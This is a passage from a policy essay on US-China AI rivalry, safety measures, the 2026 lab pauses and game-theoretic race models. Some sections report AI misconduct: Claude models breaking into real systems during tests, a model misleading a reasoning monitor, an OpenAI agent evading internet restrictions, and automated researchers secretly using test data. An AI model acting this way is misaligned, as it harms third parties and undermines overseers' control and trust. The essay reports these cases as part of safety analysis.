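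The main evidence on the other side is what the heads of Chinese companies have said. Those of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build general AI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described general AI as a starting point, with superintelligence as the goal. Transformer replies that Chinese companies spend far less than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

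The gap in spending is a poor guide to what Chinese companies want, because it reflects what they can afford. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for laboratories with fewer chips and less capital. If that explains their restraint, a better supply of chips may end it.

The views of some Chinese scientists provide a stronger reason. Yao and Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, think that true general AI must be able to act in the physical world. Someone who believes this will expect language models to fall short however large they become. More chips would not change their mind, although a language model that did much of the work of AI research might.

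The Chinese state's language is also more competitive than the critics suggest. In 2017 the government announced that it wanted China to lead the world in AI by 2030. Chen calls AI the main arena of global technological competition and says Xi has instructed China to mobilise resources nationwide to achieve a leap in its AI capabilities. He also argues that the side with better algorithms will hold the initiative on the battlefield. A government that thinks this way might pursue superintelligence once it looked achievable, and it might not announce the decision. Rendall and colleagues allow for this possibility when they say that China does not appear to be racing "at any rate in public".

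The critics are probably right that Beijing has not organised a sprint to superintelligence, but their case is weaker if they mean that China is not competing to build the most advanced AI. Washington's approach is also closer to Beijing's than it first seems. Sacks's plan to have the world run on American technology resembles AI Plus more than a Manhattan Project, and in both countries the people who speak most plainly about building superintelligence are company executives.

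The critics' case also weakens the shared-interest argument. If Chinese officials think of AI as something like electricity, and are not racing for that reason, they are also less likely to fear that it will escape human control. People regulate electricity with standards, inspections and circuit breakers, much the same tools that appear in the framework.

### What doubt does to a request for restraint

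Suppose, again using invented numbers, that an agreement would delay each country's best systems by a year. An American official thinks this would cut the risk of a disaster from 10% to 5%. A Chinese official thinks the risk is 0.2% and that the agreement would cut it to 0.1%. They agree that a disaster would harm both countries and that restraint would halve the risk. But the Chinese official expects the same delay to reduce the risk by only one-fiftieth as much, and could reasonably refuse.

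The Chinese official also has to explain why the Americans are asking. If the danger is tiny, the simplest explanation is that they want China to stay behind. The export controls make this easy to believe, and Chen's fourth risk is that countries with an advantage in AI will invoke national security to keep others down. China's state-run press read Amodei's essay the same way. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised the problem in an Associated Press report, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*. She asked what cooperation would look like if Washington wants China to cooperate on frontier safety while restricting its access to frontier chips.

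American doubters reason the same way. After Sanders's panel, Doug Kelly, who runs a lobbying group funded by Meta, said that Chinese propagandists were trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres and that lawmakers asking for more regulation were "walking right into it". Kelly has an obvious interest in data centres, but an official without one could reach the same conclusion after seeing that Xi talks about human control while China places no matching duty on its companies.

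Each government's doubts also make it harder for the other to act. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant told her group that the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. Their opponents could now say that the Americans did not believe in the danger either.

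Officials who doubt the danger may still agree to some kinds of cooperation. The Chinese official in the example would turn down a year's delay but might accept an off switch or a shared test.

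## Which safety measures cost a country capability

An off switch and a year's delay are both safety measures, but they would set back a government that wants to lead in AI by very different amounts. The argument that reducing the danger requires restraint assumes that measures with little effect on capability don't offer serious protection.

A safety measure can weaken a country's position in AI by slowing its own developers or by helping its rival's developers catch up. A pause slows the developers who observe it but reveals almost nothing to the rival. Sharing an alignment method slows no one, but it may make the rival's AI more useful.

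### How joint safety research could help a rival

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered four ways in which joint safety research could harm a country that takes part:

- The research could make the most advanced AI everywhere more capable, including in dangerous ways.
- It could improve the rival's AI more than the country's own.
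- It could reveal secrets about other sensitive technology, such as the weak points of a country's computer networks.
- It could give the rival an opening for sabotage, such as a hidden backdoor in software that the two sides wrote together.

They applied these criteria to four areas of research. They judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification mechanisms (ways to check claims about an AI system or its compute) and shared protocols for developers than on joint infrastructure and joint evaluations.

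Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Infrastructure such as a shared computing cluster can serve almost any purpose, including building more capable AI. Evaluations test what an AI system can do and how it behaves, and finding the most a system can do may require special techniques. Telling language models to think step by step, for example, made them much better at many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products.

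The ranking is based on judgement rather than measurement, and it does not account for the benefits of cooperating in each area. It also covers only research, so it does not show what a country would lose by slowing down. It does suggest that Americans and Chinese could work together on ways to check compliance with a limit on AI long before either government was willing to accept one.

### Warnings, tests and alignment methods

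Warning each other when an AI system escapes its limits would take less capability from the two countries than any of the other seven measures most relevant to loss of control. The country that is warned can block the system and search its own networks for copies, and it is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Sending a warning uses none of a developer's compute. It could reveal an unrepaired software flaw or how good the sender's AI is at hacking, but the sender can leave out most of those details and still report that something has gone wrong.

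RAND, an American think tank, concluded in *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) that incident reporting and protocols for managing risk might be a safer choice than technical cooperation. Washington and Beijing have since agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

A government can only pass on what its companies know, which may not be much in the first few weeks. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. At the time, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying that they were in a simulation. In August it discovered a fourth case, from January. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and too ready to dismiss considerable evidence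 that their targets were real. If Washington had passed the July account to Beijing, its report would have been sincere but too reassuring.

Exchanging testing methods also allows development to continue, and it lets each side look for failures the other has already seen. After its incidents, Anthropic built a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the systems the AI was supposed to attack. In this exercise, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models were willing about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about the results, partly because the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

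An exercise like this measures whether an AI system will break the rules rather than how well it can hack, so a rival would learn little from it about improving an AI's hacking. Anthropic has also published the record of the Mythos 5 incident, so anyone in China can already study it. Tests of dangerous abilities are more sensitive because, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, a good measure of such an ability could guide someone trying to build it.

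Sharing alignment techniques could reduce the risk more, because it could change how the rival's AI behaves, but it could also help the rival more. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. This improves both safety and performance.

The usual precedent for helping an enemy with safety is permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons that Rendall and colleagues cite. Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) examines transfers of nuclear safety technology. Citing Ding, Bucknall and colleagues give two reasons why the United States could share basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough for Americans to explain without revealing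 sensitive information about their weapons.

Later help with other countries' weapons was harder. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million since 2001 helping Pakistan secure its nuclear arsenal. Washington considered sharing its locks but decided that the law did not allow it. The Pakistanis suspected that an American device inside their warheads might contain a secret kill switch. Bucknall and colleagues worry similarly about backdoors in jointly built AI software.

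Politics can also hinder cooperation. The United States and China opened a nuclear security centre together outside Beijing ten years ago. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, strategic competition has since derailed the two governments' official work on nuclear security, although experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026. Those meetings may matter later, because RAND's analysts think the Soviet case shows that earlier contact between experts can be critical to cooperation.

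Some alignment methods probably resemble early locks, in that a developer can explain them without explaining how it builds its best models. But an engineer can test a lock by trying to open it without the code, whereas predicting how an AI system will behave in real use is still an open research problem. A government that shared an alignment method would therefore give up a little of its advantage for a benefit that nobody could yet measure well.

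### Testing before release and outside evaluators

Requiring developers to test a model before release mainly delays customers' access to it. In June 2026 The Decoder reported that Amodei wanted qualified outsiders to test AI models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, a government agency could then block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He compared this to the inspections that aircraft must pass.

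While testers examine a model before its release, the company can keep using it, including to help build the next one. The country loses some revenue and economic benefit, but its most advanced AI keeps improving. Continued use inside the company also limits the protection, because the break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic happened while the companies were testing their models, before customers had them.

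Testing can also miss the problem. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests did not show that its models could behave so badly. It had never run a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the target was real and could not be solved within the rules.

A rival learns nothing if each government tests only its own country's models. Joint testing is riskier because it might give the other side privileged access to the models.

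Outside evaluators who work inside a company can see more, including how it trains its models and uses them internally. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to accept such evaluators, and OpenAI later made the same promise. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for an initial eight weeks, and METR will have access to employees who may share confidential information.

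The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks companies have not given evaluators as much access as employees because they want to protect their intellectual property. The risk to that property is tolerable when the evaluators come from the same country. Hosting them takes staff time rather than compute, and it slows development only if they find something that makes the company stop.

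The loss would be far greater if the evaluator came from a rival country. A Chinese evaluator with an employee's access to Anthropic could learn a great deal about how to build a similar model, and it is hard to imagine Washington allowing that access. Each country would probably have to use its own evaluators and persuade the other to trust their findings.

### Limits on development itself

The remaining three measures slow frontier development directly. The mildest limits AI-run AI research by making a company wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek newspaper report, quotes him comparing it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction under control. The wait would give people time to study each model and keep them involved in building its successor.

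A company that has to wait before using a new model loses more time if the model would speed up its research more. If the model would make research 1.2 times as fast, a 75-day wait leaves the company about 12 days behind where it would have been, because it keeps working at the old speed. If the model would double the speed of research, the same wait leaves it about 37 days behind. In general, a wait of *w* days sets the company back *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days when the new model makes research *s* times as fast.

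Under this limit, a country gives up little capability while recursive self-improvement is weak, and much more as the process gets stronger. A safety advocate would want roughly that, but it is awkward between rivals because the temptation to cheat grows along with the danger. A rival would learn little from the limit except that a company had a much better model.

A cap on training compute limits how much computing power developers may use to train a model. It reduces the risk of losing control of AI by restricting how large a jump in capability developers can make at once. It could also mean giving up a lot of capability, since developers have improved their models largely by training them with more compute. The two countries would not lose equally. If the cap were higher than Chinese developers could reach with the chips they have, it would constrain only American developers.

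A fixed cap would also get looser over time. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after two years developers at the cap could build a model that would once have needed four times the cap. They could also spend compute on running models for longer rather than on training them. Inspectors checking a cap might have to learn about a rival's chips and data centres, but Bucknall and colleagues think research on measuring the compute used in a training run is unlikely to advance frontier AI.

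A pause would stop developers from training more capable models. It offers the most protection against future systems, although existing ones could still cause harm. It also requires the largest sacrifice, because each country gives up whatever medical, economic and military gains the new models would have brought. If chips and methods kept improving during the pause, developers might make a sudden leap when it ended.

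In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build the technology first, expects great benefits from it, and thinks companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz replies that the worry about authoritarian states applies to a pause that China does not join. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support one that included everybody.

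| Measure | How it reduces the risk | Capability it costs | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | The other side can block the system and is less likely to suspect an attack | Almost none | Possibly software flaws and the AI's skill at hacking |
| Exchange of testing methods | Each side can look for failures that the other has seen | Almost none | Little from tests of behaviour, more from tests of dangerous abilities |
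| Sharing alignment techniques | The rival's AI may behave better | None directly | How to make its AI more useful |
| Testing before release | Testers catch some failures before customers get the model | Little, but customers wait longer | Nothing, unless the rival helps with the tests |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Outsiders can check training and internal use | Staff time | Nothing from domestic evaluators, a great deal if it sends its own |
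| Limits on AI-run AI research | People can study each model before it helps build the next | Days or weeks per model, rising as AI speeds up research | That a company has a much better model |
| Caps on training compute | Developers cannot make such large jumps | Potentially a lot, mostly for the country with more chips | Details of chips and data centres |
| Pause | Nobody trains more capable systems while it lasts | All frontier progress for as long as it lasts | Almost nothing |

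### What the company pauses of 2026 cost

OpenAI and Anthropic both tried limited forms of restraint in 2026:

- In August, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), this lasted two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning stayed on hold until 28 August.
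- Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which the company published on 31 August, describes how it halted external cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
- In September, an OpenAI agent got round the internet restrictions on a training run. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company then said it would stop all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that it dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.
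- In November, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model until January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of data.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next AI model by at least six weeks, while smaller research projects continued. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and it will wait longer if it is not satisfied in January. In the preceding months it had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and it was moving more than 100 others.

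Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account on a partisan website, reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Google, meanwhile, had released four new Gemini models since mid-October.

The pauses were partial. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, both companies kept releasing frontier models, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. By the end of that month, Anthropic had put further general releases on hold until it was better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker. Investors did not seem alarmed by the pretraining delay. Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day Amodei announced it, though they had been trading for only about a week and had been volatile.

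These pauses are better evidence of what a company loses through restraint than of what a country loses. When Anthropic waits and Google does not, the most advanced American AI keeps improving, so the United States loses little capability and gains little protection. It would lose much more in a national pause. The pauses do show that companies can stop one stage of development while continuing others, and that they were willing to do so without a law or an agreement with China.

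### The case that safety needs time

Amodei opposes a pause but thinks developers should slow down. The reasons he gave in September were that he feared a more capable version of the Hugging Face attack and that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors.

He accepts that extra time is useful only if developers have something to do with it. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive people or attack computers to any significant extent. Researchers could not have learned much from them about more dangerous systems. Current models show such behaviour, so researchers can now study it. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

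Anthropic's experience supports part of this argument. The company took seven months to find its January incident, and by then it had built several newer models. It could not identify a single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It also found that a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. If a developer needs months to understand one model's failures, and AI helps it build the next model sooner than that, its understanding will fall further behind with each generation.

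Still, Amodei's figure of a year or two is a judgement rather than a calculation. Even if he is right that time helps, he could be wrong about how much.

In November Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation on frontier AI. Mynavi News describes them as follows:

1. Developers must assess the risks when they begin training a new frontier model, when they start using it internally and when they release it. They must also disclose serious incidents.
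2. A government agency, or outsiders it has approved, must test and audit models. If a model poses an unacceptable risk, the authorities can block its release, or its training and use inside the company.
3. Companies must give independent evaluators access close to that of an employee.
4. Companies must wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve the next generation.
5. Models that reach a given level of capability must meet matching standards of safety and security, or the authorities can stop their training or release.

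Only the waiting period would slow every company that builds a much more capable model. Testing and safety standards would slow a company only when its safety work had fallen behind. A developer that could show its models were safe would lose a few weeks per generation, less than the restraint argument usually implies. But if safety turned out to be much harder to achieve than capability, the same rules could amount to a pause.

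The rules might also be weak. Mowshowitz supports them as a start but doubts that tests and audits will be effective, and he thinks companies could easily write risk assessments that do little beyond satisfying the law. The AI entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, by contrast, thinks the plan depends too much on officials whom nobody has checked, and that large companies would use the rules to keep smaller ones out.

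### The case that safety can improve without slowing

Some of the failures of 2026 had ordinary causes, and the measures against them did not require a long delay in frontier development. Anthropic's incidents happened because a mistake in setting up the tests left its models connected to the internet. The company believes that isolating the tests as intended would have prevented them. Its new monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably catch this kind of behaviour. The newer models also took harmful actions less often in the hacking exercise, which suggests that training can improve behaviour fairly quickly. But Anthropic thinks its models should behave well even when other protections fail, and it cites the difficulty of testing for this as a reason for pacing frontier development.

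A more ambitious idea is to have AI do the safety research. If AI speeds up alignment research as much as it speeds up everything else, safety might keep pace without a slowdown. The best evidence for this is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which Anthropic released in August. Two of the three authors work with Anthropic, so the study is not independent.

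Automated researchers running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in teams of five, with each team assigned one of ten known problems, such as deception, flattery of users or obeying harmful requests. The researchers read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small model with it and checked the score. They repeated this for up to 48 hours and shared their results with one another.

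A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect result. Each problem had three to five benchmarks (standard tests), and a method scored zero overall unless it improved the result on all of them. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. They also banned the researchers from copying behaviour from a stronger model, and kept one benchmark hidden to see whether the improvements carried over to a test the AI had not worked on.

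The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. They beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven problems that the people tackled, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. Each automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Running five automated researchers for two full days would therefore cost about $960, excluding the cost of training the small models, compared with up to $1,200 for a single human idea.

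The comparison somewhat favors the AI, because each person had one attempt and could not test or improve their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Anthropic's summary of the study compares the 85% of the deception gap that Claude closed with the 20% that humans closed, but the 20% is the average of six people's proposals. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, and suggest that people could choose the benchmarks, let AI search for promising methods and then refine what it finds.

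In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had skipped most of its usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for Anthropic's full process on the released version. This matters because developers may eventually need weaker AI to help align stronger AI.

The study leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is finding failures nobody has tested for. Its automated researchers could improve a score because people had already identified each failure and built tests for it. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and that some failures may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark. The behaviour of Mythos 5 was such a failure, since nobody had written a test for it until after it happened. More automated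 research might have fixed it quickly, but only once Anthropic knew about it.

The AI researchers also cheated sometimes. A monitor found 39 attempts in about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4%, including cases in which they used test data and hid the fact. Chen and colleagues excluded these runs. The monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8, and it relied partly on the researchers' tendency to reveal bad behaviour in their written reasoning, which Anthropic warns future models may not do. Anthropic found in a separate experiment, described on its *Alignment Science Blog*, that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

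The evidence so far suggests that developers can fix known failures without much delay, but people still need time to find unknown ones. How much development must slow to provide serious protection therefore depends on how many dangerous failures remain undiscovered, which nobody knows. A reasonable compromise is to restrict the most capable models' work on their successors while allowing them to do safety research. Anthropic's 14-day trial does this for models that the company has judged safe to use internally.

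Some of this research already helps both countries. Chen and colleagues ran their automated researchers for a week on each of two large Chinese models, one of them Alibaba's Qwen, and reduced all ten kinds of failure together. They also published their code and benchmarks. A Chinese developer could use these without either country slowing down, though the developer would need an automated researcher about as good as Claude.

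## When restraint is in each side's own interest

Even if developers need more time to find dangerous failures, neither government can give them much by slowing down alone. If the United States slows down and China does not, China may build the first very powerful system. Each government's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, has two main models of the situation, and they lead to opposite conclusions about whether a promise to hold back could last.

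### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race between them. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at RAND in 1950, according to *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both talk and end up worse off than if neither had.

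Many people who argue for racing assume that Washington and Beijing are in a prisoner's dilemma. If they are, a treaty would be fragile even between governments that trusted each other, because each would gain by breaking it while the other kept it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner as saying that an international treaty on safety seemed "fanciful".

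In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if the other restrains, and racing if the other races. Two hunters must work together to bring down a stag, but either can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter should go after a rabbit if he expects his partner to abandon the stag, but not otherwise.

Game theorists call an outcome stable, or a Nash equilibrium, when neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Mutual racing is stable in both games, but mutual restraint is stable only in the trust dilemma. A loss of control harms both countries in either game, so a shared danger is not enough to produce restraint. The danger also has to be large enough that each country would rather hold back than race ahead of a rival that is holding back.

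### A worked example

These invented numbers illustrate how the size of the danger changes each country's incentives. Suppose winning alone is worth 1 to a country, a tied race is worth 0.5 to each, and second place is worth 0.2. If both countries restrain themselves, each gets 0.6. If either races, there is a chance *p* that people lose control of the AI and both countries get nothing, which multiplies every expected payoff by (1 − *p*).

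| What the two countries do | No risk | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0.6 each | 0.6 each | 0.6 each |
| One races alone | 1 for the racer, 0.2 for the other | 0.7 and 0.14 | 0.5 and 0.1 |
| Both race | 0.5 each | 0.35 each | 0.25 each |

If the rival restrains, a country gets 0.6 by restraining too and 1 − *p* by racing, so restraint is its best response when *p* is at least 0.4. If the rival races, the country gets 0.5(1 − *p*) by racing and only 0.2(1 − *p*) by restraining, so it should race unless disaster is certain.

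At *p* = 0.5 the countries are in a trust dilemma, where mutual restraint (a payoff of 0.6 each) and mutual racing (0.25 each) are both stable. At *p* = 0.3 they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and each gets 0.35, although both would prefer the 0.6 from mutual restraint.

The 40% threshold is very high because the example treats losing control as only slightly worse than coming second. In the essay's general rule, the threshold is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, where the gain is how much better winning alone is than mutual restraint, and the loss is how much worse a disaster is than mutual restraint. In the example, this is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6). The threshold is 50% if the loss equals the gain, 10% if the loss is nine times the gain, and 1% if it is 99 times the gain. Valuing a disaster at −3 instead of 0 in the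 example would lower the threshold to 10%.

The essay treats a ratio of nine as conservative because a disaster could mean extinction. One reader replied that a leader might care enormously about winning, perhaps because superintelligence might let him live almost forever. There is no objective way to settle this, and two officials with the same estimate of *p* could reasonably value the outcomes differently and so face different games.

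The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to come second. An American who dreads Chinese dominance has good reason to race if China races, and will want to be surer that China is holding back before doing the same, but that fear alone does not make the situation a prisoner's dilemma.

### What safety cooperation does to the choice

Suppose the two countries start at *p* = 0.5 and then share an alignment method that cuts *p* to 0.3 without limiting capability. If they were going to race anyway, each country's payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.35. This is the strongest case for the shared-interest argument, because both countries gain and neither gives up its place in the race.

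But if both countries had been holding back, the new method removes their reason to. A country that races alone now gets 0.7, compared with 0.6 if both hold back, so both race and each ends up with 0.35. The method does the most harm when it only partly succeeds. If *p* falls to just under 0.4, each country gets a little over 0.3, whereas if it falls almost to zero, each gets nearly 0.5, which is not much worse than restraint.

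This is a weak reason to refuse cooperation now, because the United States and China are not holding back. It is a better reason to think about what kind of cooperation should come first. A joint test that revealed a failure neither government had expected would leave the true danger unchanged, but it might raise their estimates of that danger from 0.3 to 0.5 and so give them a reason for restraint.

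The example also keeps the value of mutual restraint fixed at 0.6, which is probably too pessimistic. If restraint means reaching the same technology more slowly, a better alignment method also makes the slow route more valuable. If the method raised the value of mutual restraint to 0.75 and cut *p* to 0.3, restraint would remain stable.

### How many precautions each side gives up

Real developers can cut some precautions and keep others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early model of this, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if its own AI works,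 1 − *e* if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If a team knows neither its own capability nor anyone else's, cutting its precautions slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds risk when the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

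In the model, *e* is the enmity between teams and *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. When both equal 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If the two teams' enmity falls to 0.5, they take every precaution and the risk disappears, without any agreement. But when skill hardly matters, the only stable outcome is for every team to abandon all precautions.

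More surprisingly, disaster is more likely if the two hostile teams know each other's capabilities. The formulas give a 67% chance instead of 50%, because a team with a narrow lead cuts its precautions to protect that lead. This result concerns knowledge of who is ahead, much of which countries can already get from public tests of AI models. It doesn't show what would happen if rivals could inspect each other to check that both were keeping a deal on precautions, because the teams in the model cannot make one.

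### Whether states want to win or only to survive

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that racing is self-defeating on the racers' own premises. For the sake of argument, they accept that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care above all about survival.

They then reason that only a very sudden jump in capability could give such an advantage. If progress were gradual, rivals would keep up, or would see what was coming and intervene. But control is hardest in a sudden jump, because methods that worked on earlier systems may fail and researchers have little time to find new ones. On this argument, a larger advantage comes with a greater risk of losing control. Like Rendall and colleagues, they warn of a preventive war and of dictatorship at home.

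Their numerical example shows how a state could still choose to build superintelligence. The United States is about to develop it and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which would end in either a loss of control or Chinese dominance. The United States considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds, because 10% is less than 20%.

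The 20% depends on what China expects America to do, so it is not a fixed reason to race. If an agreement brought it below 10%, the United States would do better to hold back, even if Chinese restraint were still uncertain.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma as long as the chance of war, loss of control or political collapse is "non-negligible". This threshold is low because they assume that states want only to survive. If both countries hold back, both survive, so a country that races alone gains nothing and takes on some risk. In the worked example, by contrast, a lone winner gains 0.4 compared with mutual restraint, so the danger has to reach 40% before the countries face a trust dilemma.

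Whether a government wants only safety or also wants to lead the world matters more than the exact calculation of risk. A government that wants only safety should respond to even a small risk of losing control, while one that wants to lead would weigh that risk against the benefits of leading. The Trump administration's stated aim of global dominance in AI suggests the second attitude, though governments often describe defensive policies in grand terms. Chinese officials want AI for growth and national strength as well as security.

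The threat of attack can make restraint more attractive even to an ambitious government. Suppose the country racing alone in the worked example faces a 20% chance that its rival will destroy the project before it pays off, leaving the racer with nothing. Racing alone is then worth 0.8(1 − *p*), and the threshold falls from 40% to 25%. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed making such threats a policy, with cyberattacks or sabotage first and missiles as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might delay progress but would not permanently stop it, since better methods may eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. The policy might also start a war, especially if better defences ruled out sabotage and left only missiles.

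### When one country is ahead

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two unequal countries would both pause. Their model has four main variables:

- the capability gap between the leader and the country behind
- the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the loser gets nothing
- the cost of losing control, measured against the benefit of a safe win, which counts as 1
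- uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all

A country that races accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, a risk it avoids by pausing. The pause is temporary, so one of the two countries still wins eventually.

The model produces four situations. If losing control would do little enough harm, both countries race. If it would do very great harm, both pause whatever the other does. In between there is a trust dilemma, in which each pauses only if the other does. In the fourth situation, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion, the leader pauses and the country behind races to catch up.

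Their formulas give thresholds for when two equally capable countries would race, assuming the loser gets nothing and uncertainty is low (0.1 on their scale). Both race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 each would pause even if the other raced.

Now suppose one country has a lead of 0.2, on a scale where racing against a paused rival closes a gap of 0.15. If both pause, the leader wins 88% of the time. By racing alone, the country behind can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. If losing control is three times as bad as winning is good, two equal countries could both pause, but here the country behind races, because it will pause only if losing control is at least about 3.6 times as bad. The leader pauses anyway, since it is still the favourite and doesn't want the extra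 risk.

An American lead could therefore make it easier for the United States to slow down and harder to persuade China to do the same, because a pause that preserves the existing order offers little to the country behind. Sharing the benefits could help. Under the formulas, if the loser received 30% of the winner's benefit instead of nothing, the country behind would join the pause once the cost reached about 2.2, and both would hold back at a cost of three. The leader would have to offer a share that its rival believed it would actually receive.

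The results depend heavily on the 15% risk. Roussel and colleagues support it with surveys of researchers, including one of more than 2,700 in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. That shows that many experts are worried, but it doesn't establish 15% as the risk of racing in particular. If the risk in the formulas is 5% instead, the cost at which equal countries could both pause rises from about 1.6 to 2.9, because racing is more tempting when it is safer, as in the worked example.

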